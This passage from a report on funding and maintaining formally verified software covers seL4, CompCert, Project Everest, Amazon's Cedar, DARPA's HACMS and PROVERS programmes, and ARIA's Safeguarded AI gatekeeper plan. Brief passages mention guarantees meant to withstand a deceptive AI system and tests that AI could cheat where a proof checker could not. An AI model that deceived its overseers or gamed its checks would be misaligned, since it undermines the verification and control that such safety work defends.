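The proofs have two further gaps on every type of processor. They do not cover a single kernel running on several cores at once, although nearly all modern servers have many cores. Proofcraft is working on a simpler multicore design in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. The proofs also leave out the start-up code and the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach.

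The gaps are due partly to technical difficulty and partly to limited funding. In a comment under *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (Heiser, 2021), Heiser wrote that one proof under way at Proofcraft still needed "a few person-years" of highly specialized work and was not fully funded. Three person-years would cost $600,000 at the assumed rate, more than twice the foundation's membership income in 2025. Users may therefore wait a long time for verification if no large funder needs their hardware.

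Code outside the proofs can contain ordinary bugs, and AI has made these easier to find. In the second half of 2026, the foundation released seL4 17.0.0, which fixed problems in unverified versions. The release followed an audit of the unproved code in verified versions. In *seL4 News*, the foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the problems and urges users to upgrade because some changes affect security.

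## CompCert, Project Everest and Amazon: verified software with a corporate customer

New proofs for seL4 have mostly come when a government or large customer wanted them. Three other verified software projects have had corporate users for years. AbsInt, a German company, sells licences for CompCert, a verified compiler from Inria, a French public research institute. Microsoft, Mozilla and others run code from Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started to make secure communication software more reliable. Amazon verifies parts of its own cloud services, including an authorization language called Cedar. These companies have a reason to pay for maintenance, but only of the parts they use.

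### CompCert's proof

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and can introduce errors in the process. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) cites studies that found numerous bugs in every compiler they examined. An engineer could prove that the C code for a power grid's backup controller is correct and still install an unsafe program because the compiler mistranslated the code.

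CompCert's central theorem is that the compiled program does only what the source program allows. For example, if a C program adds the results of two functions, the first of which prints "f" and the second "g", both "fg" and "gf" are legal outputs because C does not fix the order of the two calls. CompCert always calls the second function first, so the compiled program prints "gf". This is consistent with the theorem, but printing only "g" would violate it. The theorem does not cover source code with errors such as writing past the end of an array, because the C standard lets a compiler do anything with those.

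CompCert translates a program in many small passes, through 11 intermediate languages. The team proved 15 of the passes correct separately and then chained the proofs together. The result was 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq) and took 6 person-years. At the $200,000 a person-year assumed for the earlier projects, that would cost $1.2 million. The proof covers the translation from C to assembly language, a readable form of machine code. Users still have to trust the assembler and linker that produce the final file.

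The compiled code also had to be fast. On PowerPC and Arm processors, it ran at least twice as fast as code from GCC, a widely used free compiler, with GCC's optimizations switched off. It was about 20% slower than GCC's code at a high optimization setting. Makers of highly critical software had often switched optimizations off for fear of compiler bugs, so CompCert could make their software faster as well as safer.

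### Why engine and aircraft makers pay for it

MTU Friedrichshafen makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power stations. *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) describes how MTU had to spend money and effort to keep using its previous compiler, an unverified commercial product with a good record. New bugs turned up from time to time, and MTU had to assess each one and sometimes change its code and review checklists. When the supplier ended standard support for a version, MTU could pay substantial fees to learn whether newly found bugs affected that version, or pay to qualify a newer one.

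Aircraft makers have a similar reason to pay. In early 2026 AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus, qualified CompCert for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), this was the first time developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a compiler. Formal verification of the source code can now replace some of the tests on the compiled code that the safety standard would otherwise require. In both industries, then, the standards let companies use a proof to save money, and companies can include that saving in their budgets.

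### What the licences pay for and what they restrict

According to CompCert's *Downloads* page, the compiler is not free software. Anyone may download the source code, including the proofs, for research, teaching or evaluation. Commercial users need a contract with AbsInt, which has marketed and supported CompCert under an agreement with Inria since June 2014.

This arrangement has coincided with steady maintenance. CompCert's news page lists 22 numbered releases from September 2014 to February 2026, about two a year. Many of them fixed bugs or made the proofs work with newer versions of Rocq, and AbsInt contributed the code that helps engineers debug programs on PowerPC. CompCert has also had support beyond licence income, since its lead developer, Xavier Leroy, has worked at Inria. The public site refers buyers to AbsInt's sales office instead of listing prices, so it is hard to tell how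 much of the upkeep the licences cover.

The licences also require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the ban on commercial use. For example, researchers in Grenoble and the chip company Kalray added new optimizations and support for one of Kalray's processors, and their version of CompCert carries the same ban. Using it in a commercial product would apparently require an agreement with AbsInt. The free licence can also be revoked, which is a drawback for anyone planning permanent infrastructure around it.

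Inria and AbsInt let companies use some of CompCert's most reusable parts, including the general libraries, the parser and the formal definition of C, under the LGPL, a free-software licence that allows the code to be linked into closed products. A company can therefore build its own verification tool on CompCert's definition of C without paying, but it cannot do the same with most of the compiler's passes or their proofs.

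AbsInt keeps some extras for its customers, including Valex, which checks the final program file against the assembly code (AbsInt, *Try CompCert now*). Valex covers some of the gap that the proof leaves at the assembler and linker, but users of the free version do not get it.

### What Project Everest put into products

Microsoft Research began Project Everest in 2016 to build verified replacements for the software behind HTTPS, which secures web traffic. Its main partners were Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. At the start, 21 people at Microsoft and four in France expressed interest in taking part, at different levels of involvement. Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues look back on the work in *Project Everest* (2026).

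The Everest team wrote programs and proofs together in F\*, a language that turns claims about a program into logical formulas and passes most of them to the automatic solver Z3. The code is now about 1.3 million lines long. A full rebuild takes about two hours on a large server, and Z3 proves about 622,000 separate facts in that time.

The cryptographic library HACL\* has about 245,000 lines of source, from which the tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. That is less than two lines of source per line of output, compared with 23 lines of proof per line of C in seL4. The comparison makes Everest look better than it should, because cryptographic routines are more self-contained than an operating-system kernel and one general routine can generate versions for several processors. But general routines also reduce maintenance, since a proof engineer who repairs the general proof does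 not have to repair each version separately.

Companies and open-source projects took the parts they wanted:

- Mozilla uses HACL\* for about 17 cryptographic algorithms in Firefox's security library.
- Jason Donenfeld put Everest's code for Curve25519, a method of agreeing on secret keys, into the Linux kernel for the WireGuard private-network software.
- Python adopted much of HACL\* after a reported vulnerability, starting with the functions that compute digital fingerprints of data.
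- Microsoft uses Everest's parser generator, EverParse, in its Azure cloud and in Windows.

A parser works out the structure of incoming data, and attackers often exploit mistakes in parsers by sending malformed messages. EverParse takes an engineer's description of the correct format and generates verified C code that rejects anything else. Since 2021, EverParse code has checked the headers of every network message entering or leaving Azure's network virtualization software. About 5,000 lines of description produce 30,000 lines of C, which has run for five years without incident.

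Microsoft's product teams set conditions that a purely academic project might have skipped. They would accept at most a 2% loss of network throughput. They also required a proof that the parser never reads the same input twice, because an attacker could change the data between reads. The researchers had to add this proof quickly to meet product deadlines.

Adopters had their own requests. Mozilla wanted to copy a few files into its code instead of depending on an external library. For Python, the team had to revise the code and proofs to handle running out of memory, a case the original model had not fully covered.

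### The proof Everest left unfinished

TLS, the protocol underneath HTTPS, begins with a handshake in which the browser and server agree on secret keys. It then uses these keys to encrypt the data they exchange. Everest verified the encryption stage but never completed a machine-checked proof that its handshake code was secure. It also dropped its plan to verify the HTTPS layer.

The team had a detailed paper proof of the hardest part, how TLS derives its keys. Applying it to the code required expertise in the TLS standard, the cryptographic argument, the low-level program and the proof techniques of F\*, and no single member had all four. The pandemic ended the team's regular meetings in 2020. That year the F\* developers also turned to getting EverParse into Windows, where a product team wanted it. Nobody in industry was waiting for the handshake proof, and the shift to EverParse contributed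 to the end of one attempt to formalize the paper proof in F\*.

Microsoft used the handshake code without the proof. The code was the default in early versions of msquic, Microsoft's implementation of the QUIC communication protocol, until the company's existing TLS library supported the latest version of TLS. Another project, Bert13, has since proved a TLS implementation secure using Everest's tools, cryptographic code and paper proof. Bert13 combines results from several proof tools, and there is still no single theorem covering the whole protocol.

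### Who maintains the parts now

Project Everest has wound down, but former members maintain much of what it built. Its successor projects have no single owner.

| Part | Status in 2026 | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| F\* | Still evolving, with more than a million lines of code and proof in its automatic builds | Former Everest members |
| HACL\* | Gaining new algorithms and features | Former members, with a separate build system at Inria |
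| EverParse | Part of the Windows build system and spreading to other products | Microsoft researchers and engineers |
| TLS handshake | Proof incomplete and code no longer the default in msquic | Bert13 pursues the same goal with new code |

Each part of Project Everest has its own repository and tests. The team also set up a system to build the latest versions together four times a day and record the last combination that worked, so that developers would quickly notice when a change to F\* broke a proof in HACL\*. At least one person worked on these build systems for several years, and the team completely overhauled them at least three times.

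Proofs that rely on Z3 can be fragile. Even renaming a variable may change the solver's search enough that a proof that used to succeed fails or times out. In 2017 and 2018, F\* was changing so fast that the team kept HACL\* on an older version, and updating it took nearly a year. The team also stayed on a 2019 version of Z3 until it began upgrading in 2024.

Mozilla and Python largely avoid this work because they copy the generated C code. The team made that code readable enough for an adopter's engineers to maintain without the researchers. But if a Python developer fixed a problem by editing the C directly, the proof would cover only the old code.

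Microsoft reduced this risk by putting F\*, Z3 and the rest of the EverParse tools into the build system that every Windows developer uses. When an engineer changes a format description, the tools must regenerate the C code. Ahman and colleagues report that nobody has patched the generated code by hand.

Microsoft is trying a different division of labour for SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. Engineers are rewriting SymCrypt in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, where proof engineers verify it. The engineers can edit source code they understand instead of asking an F\* expert to change it.

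### Cedar: a proved model and a tested program

Amazon's Cedar is a language for stating who may do what. A grid operator could write one policy that permits engineers to change a controller's settings and another that forbids any change during a storm. If an engineer tries to change a setting during a storm, both policies apply and Cedar refuses the request. Amazon has proved in Lean that a "forbid" policy overrides a "permit" policy, whatever the policies contain and whatever their order.

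Amazon is one of Cedar's main customers. Two Amazon services, Verified Permissions and Verified Access, run on it (Torlak 2024). A mistake in Cedar could let an outsider into the systems of companies that use those services.

The Lean proofs concern a simplified model, while the software that customers run is in Rust. luxas.dev counts 1,600 lines in the core of the model and 11,600 in the Rust version. No proof connects the two. Instead, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses the following process when it changes the language:

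1. Engineers update the Lean model and repair any proofs that the change has broken.
2. They make the corresponding change in Rust, where they can concentrate on speed and ease of use.
3. A program generates millions of random combinations of policies, data and requests and checks that the model and the Rust code give the same answers.
4. Amazon releases the new version only if the model, the proofs and the tests are up to date.

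According to Lean's website, the model takes five microseconds per test, so it can run a million tests in five seconds.

Random testing can miss rare mistakes. If a bug affected one in a billion of the generated inputs, a run of ten million tests would have about a 1% chance of finding it, and an attacker would search for such an input deliberately. Even so, Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, reports that random testing found 25 bugs early in Cedar's development and failed proof attempts found 4, while the model was still written in the verification language Dafny. The proofs remain useful because comparing two programs cannot expose a mistake they share.

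Amazon used a different method for the engine that decides whether to allow requests to its cloud services. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how engineers rebuilt the existing engine in Dafny and translated the verified result into Java. As with Everest's C, the Java had to be readable, partly so that colleagues would trust it. Before switching to the new engine, the engineers compared its behaviour with 10¹⁵ samples from the running service. They needed real data because customers depended on how the old engine behaved, regardless of what the specification said.

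### When companies share their work

Amazon released Cedar as open source in May 2023 (AWS, *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control*, 2023). Its public repositories include the Lean specification and the testing framework, so outsiders can rerun the proofs as well as read the code. Cedar is now a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation. That should reassure companies that do not want to depend on a competitor's product. But a foundation may have little money for proofs, as seL4's budgets show, and Cedar's upkeep presumably still relies heavily on Amazon's engineers.

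How a company earns money from verified software probably explains much of the difference in openness. AbsInt sells CompCert itself, so free commercial use would take away its income. Amazon sells services that run on Cedar, so it can give away the language and still charge for them. Microsoft does not make its money from implementations of public encryption standards. Everest's members also thought security research should be open to public scrutiny, and developed their code in public from the start.

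Specifications of a company's own systems are harder to share. Microsoft published EverParse, but the descriptions of its internal message formats are part of the Windows source code. The researchers had to work out the formats of more than a hundred kinds of message from existing programs, and much of that work would be useless outside Microsoft. A power company that paid for a mathematical model of its grid might keep it private for the same reason, and to avoid helping an attacker.

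### Guarantees with no buyer

Some of Everest's guarantees attracted little interest. The team built and verified a layer that detects what a processor can do and picks the fastest suitable cryptographic code. No outside adopter has asked for it, because most already had unverified detection code that covered more processors.

Adopters have also accepted a large amount of trusted software. F\* has no small, separate proof checker like Lean's, so users have to trust all of F\*, as well as Z3. Developers have found 26 bugs in F\* that could let it accept a false claim, three of which were still unfixed when Ahman and colleagues wrote. They point out that ordinary programs rarely trigger such bugs. This is less reassuring for AI-written proofs, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed.

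End-to-end proofs have the weakest market. Ahman and colleagues doubt that a single theorem about TLS would make much difference to adopters who could already use Bert13. Amazon likewise sells services built on Cedar without a proof that the Rust code matches the model. Ordinary customers may reasonably decide that testing covers the remaining gaps well enough, but a guarantee meant to withstand a capable attacker or a deceptive AI system has to close them. Nuclear and aviation standards gave CompCert's customers a financial reason to want a stronger guarantee. A grid operator would have a similar reason to pay for a proved limit on blackouts if its regulator accepted the proof in place of other costly checks.

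## DARPA: verification bought through fixed-term government programmes

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has paid for several recent proofs about the seL4 kernel. It had already used the kernel in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and protected a small drone and a full-sized helicopter against hackers. A newer programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary engineers update proofs as code changes. DARPA pays for results that outsiders can test by a set date. But every programme has a planned end, after which someone else has to maintain what the teams built.

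### How a DARPA programme works

DARPA funds outside teams rather than running its own laboratories. It hires programme managers, usually for three to five years, to design programmes around technical goals. The manager invites proposals, picks several teams and divides the work into phases. Teams often take competing approaches to the same problem, and a team that does badly in one phase may get no money for the next. A separate red team of professional attackers may test what the others have built.

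HACMS had three 18-month phases. Its managers were Kathleen Fisher (who later moved to ARIA), John Launchbury and Ray Richards. The field is small, and Launchbury also founded Galois, one of the main contractors, according to Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA "Game Changer" Award*.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards explain in *The HACMS program* (2017) that it was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme that seL4 and CompCert already existed. Public research bodies in Australia and France had produced them, so DARPA could spend its money on getting verified software into real vehicles.

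DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) lists $16.1 million for HACMS in the 2013 budget year, $23.1 million in 2014 and a request for $29.0 million in 2015. The total is $68.2 million, or about 340 person-years at the $200,000 per person-year assumed for earlier projects. The original seL4 verification took 20 person-years, but the comparison is rough because HACMS also paid for flight tests, a red team and work on four vehicles.

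### From a hobbyist's drone to Boeing's helicopter

HACMS paired each open research vehicle with a restricted one. For aircraft, the open vehicle was a commercial quadcopter. The restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. Researchers developed their tools on the drone, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, describe the work from the contractors' side. The team split it into four technical areas:

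- **Operating systems:** NICTA, the Australian institute behind seL4, supplied the kernel and wrote eChronos, a small operating system for the drone's flight computer.
- **Control software:** Galois created Ivory, a programming language that produces C code, and rewrote the drone's flight control in it.
- **System design:** Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, and the University of Minnesota built AGREE and Resolute, two tools that analyse a model of how a vehicle's components connect.
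- **Vehicles:** Boeing supplied the helicopter and the engineers who knew it.

Ivory prevents many common mistakes by leaving out the features that cause them. Its arrays have a fixed length and its programs cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses, so a programmer cannot accidentally write past the end of an array and overwrite other data.

Resolute catches mistakes in the overall design. One claim is that the drone executes only unmodified commands from its ground station. Resolute splits this claim into two parts: the encryption works, and every path from the radio to the motors passes through the component that decrypts messages. If an engineer later adds a connection that bypasses decryption, Resolute rechecks the design and the claim fails.

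### What the red team could do

The red team first attacked the unmodified vehicles and found serious flaws in all four. At the end of each phase, it attacked the new versions. The table shows how its access to the aircraft grew.

| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | Six weeks with the vehicles, source code and documents | Took over the drone in flight and compromised the helicopter within an hour |
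| Phase 1 | Six weeks with all code and design documents, but wireless attacks only | Could not break into the drone |
| Phase 2 | The same, plus administrator rights over a Linux system on board | Wrecked the camera software but could not disturb the flight |
| Phase 3 | An infected maintenance device and a camera with malware already installed | Could not make the helicopter leave its permitted area |

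The Phase 1 result is weaker evidence for formal verification than it seems, because the original drone had no security. The red team hijacked it partly through unencrypted radio messages, an attack that ordinary encryption would have stopped without any proofs.

In Phase 2, a harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide the computer that communicates with the ground station into two partitions. One held the verified code, and the other ran Linux and an unverified camera program. They included unverified software because real vehicles nearly always contain some that is impractical to replace. The attackers could run any code inside the Linux partition, but seL4 still confined them to it. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a repeat of this test on the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board. The pilots noticed no difference in how it flew.

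The power grid's monitor and backup controller would need the same protection. But Fisher and colleagues report no comparison with a carefully built, unverified kernel, so the test cannot show how much of the protection came from the proofs.

### What the team proved and what it assumed

By the end of Phase 1 the team had proved three properties of the drone's software:

1. It never reads or writes memory that it should not.
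2. It drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
3. If a valid message reaches the drone, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

In Phase 3 the helicopter also gained a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The team proved that the geofence code is correct, and seL4 prevents other programs from tampering with it. If staying inside the area were the only property that mattered, an AI system could fly the helicopter without being verified.

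None of these proofs shows that a command is wise. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that causes a crash, and that an attacker who steals the user's identity can do the same. They also accepted that an attacker can always jam the radio. Fisher and colleagues excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct.

Some important software had no proof either. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because of its hardware. The team considered this acceptable because the computer running seL4 stood between VxWorks and the outside world. The tool that assembled the final software from the design model was mostly unverified. AGREE proves that a system behaves correctly if each component does, so the engineers had to establish each component's behaviour by other means, sometimes by testing.

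### After the money ended

At the start, DARPA promised a set of public tools integrated into one software workbench, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *DARPA seeks to beef up embedded computer system security*. The aircraft team released its models, software and tools as open source, but some later fared better than others.

The tools that Collins Aerospace (2025), the successor to Rockwell Collins, presented for its PROVERS project are a good guide to what lasted. They still include seL4, AGREE and the modelling language that the HACMS team used, but not Ivory or eChronos. Engineers now write application code in Rust, which offers much of the same memory safety as Ivory and has far more users. The drone's flight software is probably of little use to anyone starting a new project today, because it was written in Ivory.

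In Phase 3, HACMS researchers studied how to apply the methods to other military systems, including ground robots, ship controls and satellites, and sometimes built a working demonstration. Rockwell Collins then won a DARPA contract to apply them to US Navy programmes, as Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* reported. In 2021 DARPA invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to try to break into the drone, and nobody succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

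The abstracts for seL4 Summit (2026) give an idea of who was using the kernel nine years after HACMS. The US Air Force's research laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory have built satellite software on it. Another project, now at the proof-of-concept stage, is putting it under the Army's software for robotic ground vehicles. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 for ten years and helped build products on it. ABB, which makes protection and control systems for energy infrastructure, is evaluating it as a way to run safety-critical and ordinary functions on the same hardware, which is close to what the grid operator in the running example would need. Much of this is still development work, however, and governments are paying for a good part of it.

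### DARPA's account and a less flattering one

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) presents HACMS as the start of a revolution. The document describes tools that can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities in nearly all of the US military's present and future systems, and argues that a proof that a system behaves correctly "implies someone cannot hack it."

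HACMS's managers were more careful. They stressed that a proof applies only if its assumptions hold, and gave the example of CompCert, a compiler in which a testing project had found bugs, all in places where the proof at the time relied on unproved assumptions. The red team's final report was also more modest than DARPA's brochure. It described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack", which is still high praise for research prototypes.

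Adoption has been slower than the demonstrations suggested. DARPA concedes that the tools demand expertise and are less polished than ordinary development software. Martin Dehnel-Wild is chief scientist of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit, Dehnel-Wild blames the field for over-promising, for tools that are painful to use and hardly work together, and for tending to stay in the lab instead of supporting customers. Kry10 sells that kind of support, so the criticism suits its business, but engineers at Collins Aerospace have a similar complaint. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, list the lack of commercially licensed and supported tools among the barriers to adoption.

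A fixed-term research programme is badly suited to removing that barrier because it favours work that makes a strong final demonstration, such as a red team failing to break into a helicopter. An engineer choosing tools for a ten-year project may care more about better error messages and telephone support, which make weak demonstrations.

### PROVERS: proofs that ordinary engineers can maintain

DARPA (2023) announced PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) in March 2023. The programme mainly aims to reduce the effort of changing verified software, such as the person-year that seL4's team spent on reply capabilities. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of large verification projects, including seL4, in which proof size grew with the square of statement size, so a specification twice as long would need a proof four times as long.

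DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month programme with three phases. Some teams develop proof tools, others supply the platforms to try them on, a red team attacks the results, and a separate research centre measures them. The tools are meant to fit into the way engineers already work and reduce the labour of repairing proofs. DARPA was still answering applicants' questions in May 2023, so the programme will end in November 2026 at the earliest.

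DARPA's programme page gives no total budget. BAE Systems received $6 million for its part (BAE Systems, 2024), enough for 30 person-years at the assumed rate. Collins Aerospace leads another team, INSPECTA, whose members include Carnegie Mellon University, Kansas State University and DornerWorks, an engineering company. Also on the team, Proofcraft verifies the seL4 kernel and makes its proofs more general and less fragile, the University of New South Wales automates the verification of Microkit, a framework for building systems on seL4, and the University of Kansas works on repairing proofs with AI (Collins Aerospace, 2024).

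Military funding can limit who takes part. DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) warned that if a team's Phase 2 platform was classified, its partners would need existing security clearances. A volunteer who maintains an open-source proof tool is unlikely to have a clearance.

### What PROVERS has produced so far

The clearest gain for seL4 is the DARPA-funded work that let one proof cover many Arm boards. This work fits Proofcraft's role in the team. A more general proof needs fewer repairs because fewer changes affect it.

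PROVERS has also improved tools that people can use on other software. CN, which the University of Cambridge developed for verifying C code, matured considerably during the programme. Galois used it to verify an Ethernet driver for a system already in service. The schedule and budget were tight, so its engineers verified the existing driver instead of writing a new one. After HACMS, Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code, because it is much easier to write code and proof together than to work out afterwards what the code was supposed to do. Galois's work suggests that better tools are making it less important to follow this advice. However, Galois had to replace seL4's system calls with stand-ins that had only minimal specifications.

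HAMR, an open-source framework from Kansas State University, generates C or Rust code from a system model. An engineer writes a contract for each component, stating what the component may assume and what it must guarantee. HAMR can use the same contract for a proof, automatic tests and a monitor that watches the running system. Provable-safety approaches need all three, and a shared contract reduces the risk that the proof and the monitor rest on different specifications.

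Writing contracts takes training, so Tahat and colleagues tried to have AI do it. They used the temperature controller of an isolette, an incubator for newborn babies, as their example. They started with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which ran for 33 minutes without completing one block of contracts. They then gave it a set of reusable rules drawn from earlier successes and from the verifier's error messages. For example, a contract can express the requirement that the heater setting "shall not be changed" within a certain temperature range only if it has a variable that stores the previous setting.

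With the rules, the agent produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of English requirements. In a second experiment, it wrote the application code, fixed about 17 type errors and passed every check in under 20 minutes. The recorded runs with and without the rules used different versions of OpenAI's model, so the newer model may explain part of the improvement. The isolette is a textbook case, and the team had not yet tried the method on DornerWorks' system. A person still has to check the contracts against the English requirements.

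AI can also write proofs for seL4. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes AutoReal-Prover, which takes a theorem and its surrounding definitions, writes a complete Isabelle proof and explains each step in English for anyone who has to repair it later. This would help most when a change breaks proofs but leaves the theorems intact, and less with a change like reply capabilities, which required the team to alter some of the invariants.

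### Who pays between programmes

Other DARPA programmes also left behind shared tools. SafeDocs produced kits for building verified parsers and a method for precisely defining a document format based on how people actually use it. In PEARLS, a smaller project on using AI to write and repair proofs, Galois automated some of the work in its own verification tools. PEARLS led to PROVERS.

In practice, the next programme has often paid to maintain earlier tools. Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* describes the group's PROVERS work as building on its HACMS project and on a later one called CASE. Many of the same people have been involved throughout, including Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, and AGREE has survived with them, though Ivory has not. A tool lasts this way only while DARPA keeps returning to the same problem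 and the new teams still want the tool.

DARPA's managers expected the market to take over. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs, that contractors would learn to produce them, and that the same companies would then make verified insulin pumps and pacemakers. A panel at the 2026 seL4 Summit met to discuss why this kind of market has been slow to form. Regulators will not require formal verification until the tools are mature and enough people are trained, and companies will not invest in tools or training until someone requires verification.

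Foundations can do part of the job. The seL4 Foundation has funded improvements to the tools that check the compiled kernel against the C code, but its membership fees are tiny compared with the $23.1 million HACMS received in 2014 alone. The Trusted Computing Center of Excellence, an American organization, wants to maintain a curated collection of verified code, tools and training materials, and to fund it with profits from its services. In 2026 much of this was still a plan, and the centre was asking for help with teaching materials.

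Europe may offer the best prospect of steady demand. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software and applies in full from December 2027. The draft standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification, so a company with a verified product would have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors, on top of its proofs. June Andronick proposed adding proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality as accepted ways to reduce risk. The drafters have agreed, although the standard is not yet final. If the final version keeps these additions, companies that sell products based on seL4 will have a commercial reason to keep its proofs up to date.

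## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: a government programme for AI safety tools

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding verification tools to make advanced AI safe, whereas DARPA had funded verified vehicles and improved some tools in the process. ARIA's programme, Safeguarded AI, is the closest thing so far to a public attempt to build the infrastructure that provable-safety approaches need. ARIA has since cancelled two planned competitions, changed the programme's main purpose and replaced the director who designed it. The programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA has not decided who will maintain the tools.

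### The gatekeeper plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, a software engineer and lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, designed the programme. ARIA (2024) committed £59 million to it over four years and still reports that total.

The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. To use AI on a power grid, for example, experts would first write a world model of the grid and a specification. AI would then produce a controller and a certificate. The grid operator would install the controller only if a small, trusted program accepted the certificate, and would not connect a powerful general-purpose AI directly to its power stations.

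Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas. The first would create a language and platform for world models, specifications and certificates. The second would develop the machine learning needed to use them, and the third would test the result in real industries. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA wanted a working proof of concept in one domain, such as grid balancing or supply chains, by the end of the programme.

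According to Ammann, who had taken over as director by May 2026, the original plan was also for the demonstration to build a political consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

The table lists the programme's main funding calls. The £3.4 million for social integration comes from the government's procurement site, Find a Tender.

| Work | Advertised budget | Teams | What happened |
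|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5 million | 22 projects | 15 still active in August 2026 |
| Platform and user interfaces | £14.2 million | 3 to 6 planned | Due to run until late 2027 |
| Social integration | £3.4 million | 6 | Funded |
| Machine learning | £18 million | 1 planned | Cancelled in 2025, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications in industry | – | 9 in the first phase | Second phase cancelled |
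| Cybersecurity | £20 million | 8 projects | £22 million awarded in 2026 |

With £22 million for cybersecurity, these sums come to £61.1 million, not counting the nine industrial teams. Either ARIA paid out less than it advertised for some calls, or the programme has received more than £59 million.

### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning competition

ARIA ran the machine-learning competition in two phases. It first paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. In the second phase, which DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) dates to June 27, 2025, ARIA sought a single founding team. The winner would be a nonprofit with strong governance and security, and would work from early 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA also asked applicants to propose technical milestones for the whole period.

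Shortly before applications closed, ARIA called it off. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pointed the same way for the last four or five models.
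2. General-purpose models would therefore soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million team was supposed to develop.
3. A specialized team would then add much less than ARIA had hoped, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen.
4. Better tools, by contrast, would become more useful as models improved.
5. The tools could even speed up that improvement. AI companies want hard new tasks for training, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests.

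Dalrymple had not realized that stopping so late was possible. He mentioned the likely outcome to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive, Ilan Gur, agreed to this during a call soon afterwards.

The forecast about general models has held up well for software and mathematics. In its 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA cites a test of 12,504 specifications in which off-the-shelf models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Since then, AI has also written a verified checker for Lean and formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. These results don't show that a general model can find a certificate for a neural network that runs a power grid, which is closer to what Dalrymple originally had in mind.

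The decision also made a public programme more dependent on private companies' models. Proof checking removes the need to trust a model's proofs, but people may still rely on the model to draft or explain specifications. Ammann therefore lists the reliability and alignment of future models among the programme's open questions, including whether it can assume models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

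### Why agreement on gatekeepers became less likely

In the 2026 thesis, Ammann judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's explanation for cancelling the second phase of industrial applications suggests why. The original plan allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI that had both civilian and harmful uses openly available. Dalrymple could then have offered governments and companies a safer way to use it, in which they would get a certified product, such as a grid controller or clinical-trial plan, without access to the model being opened to everyone.

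ARIA concluded that progress in AI had disproved that assumption. If people can already use such models through an ordinary chat service, a successful gatekeeper for the power grid doesn't take that access away. The gatekeeper could still make the grid safer, but would be much less likely to change how companies release AI. Ammann responded by concentrating on making society more resilient to AI already in circulation, starting with computer security.

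This change affected teams already at work. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced nine teams for the first phase of applications, two of them led by Oxford. ARIA let all the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few, but dropped the competition planned to follow. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of their processes. It is now working with industrial partners to turn the models into products.

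### A common language for models

Ammann's plan divides the tools into theory, infrastructure, interaction between people and AI, and social integration.

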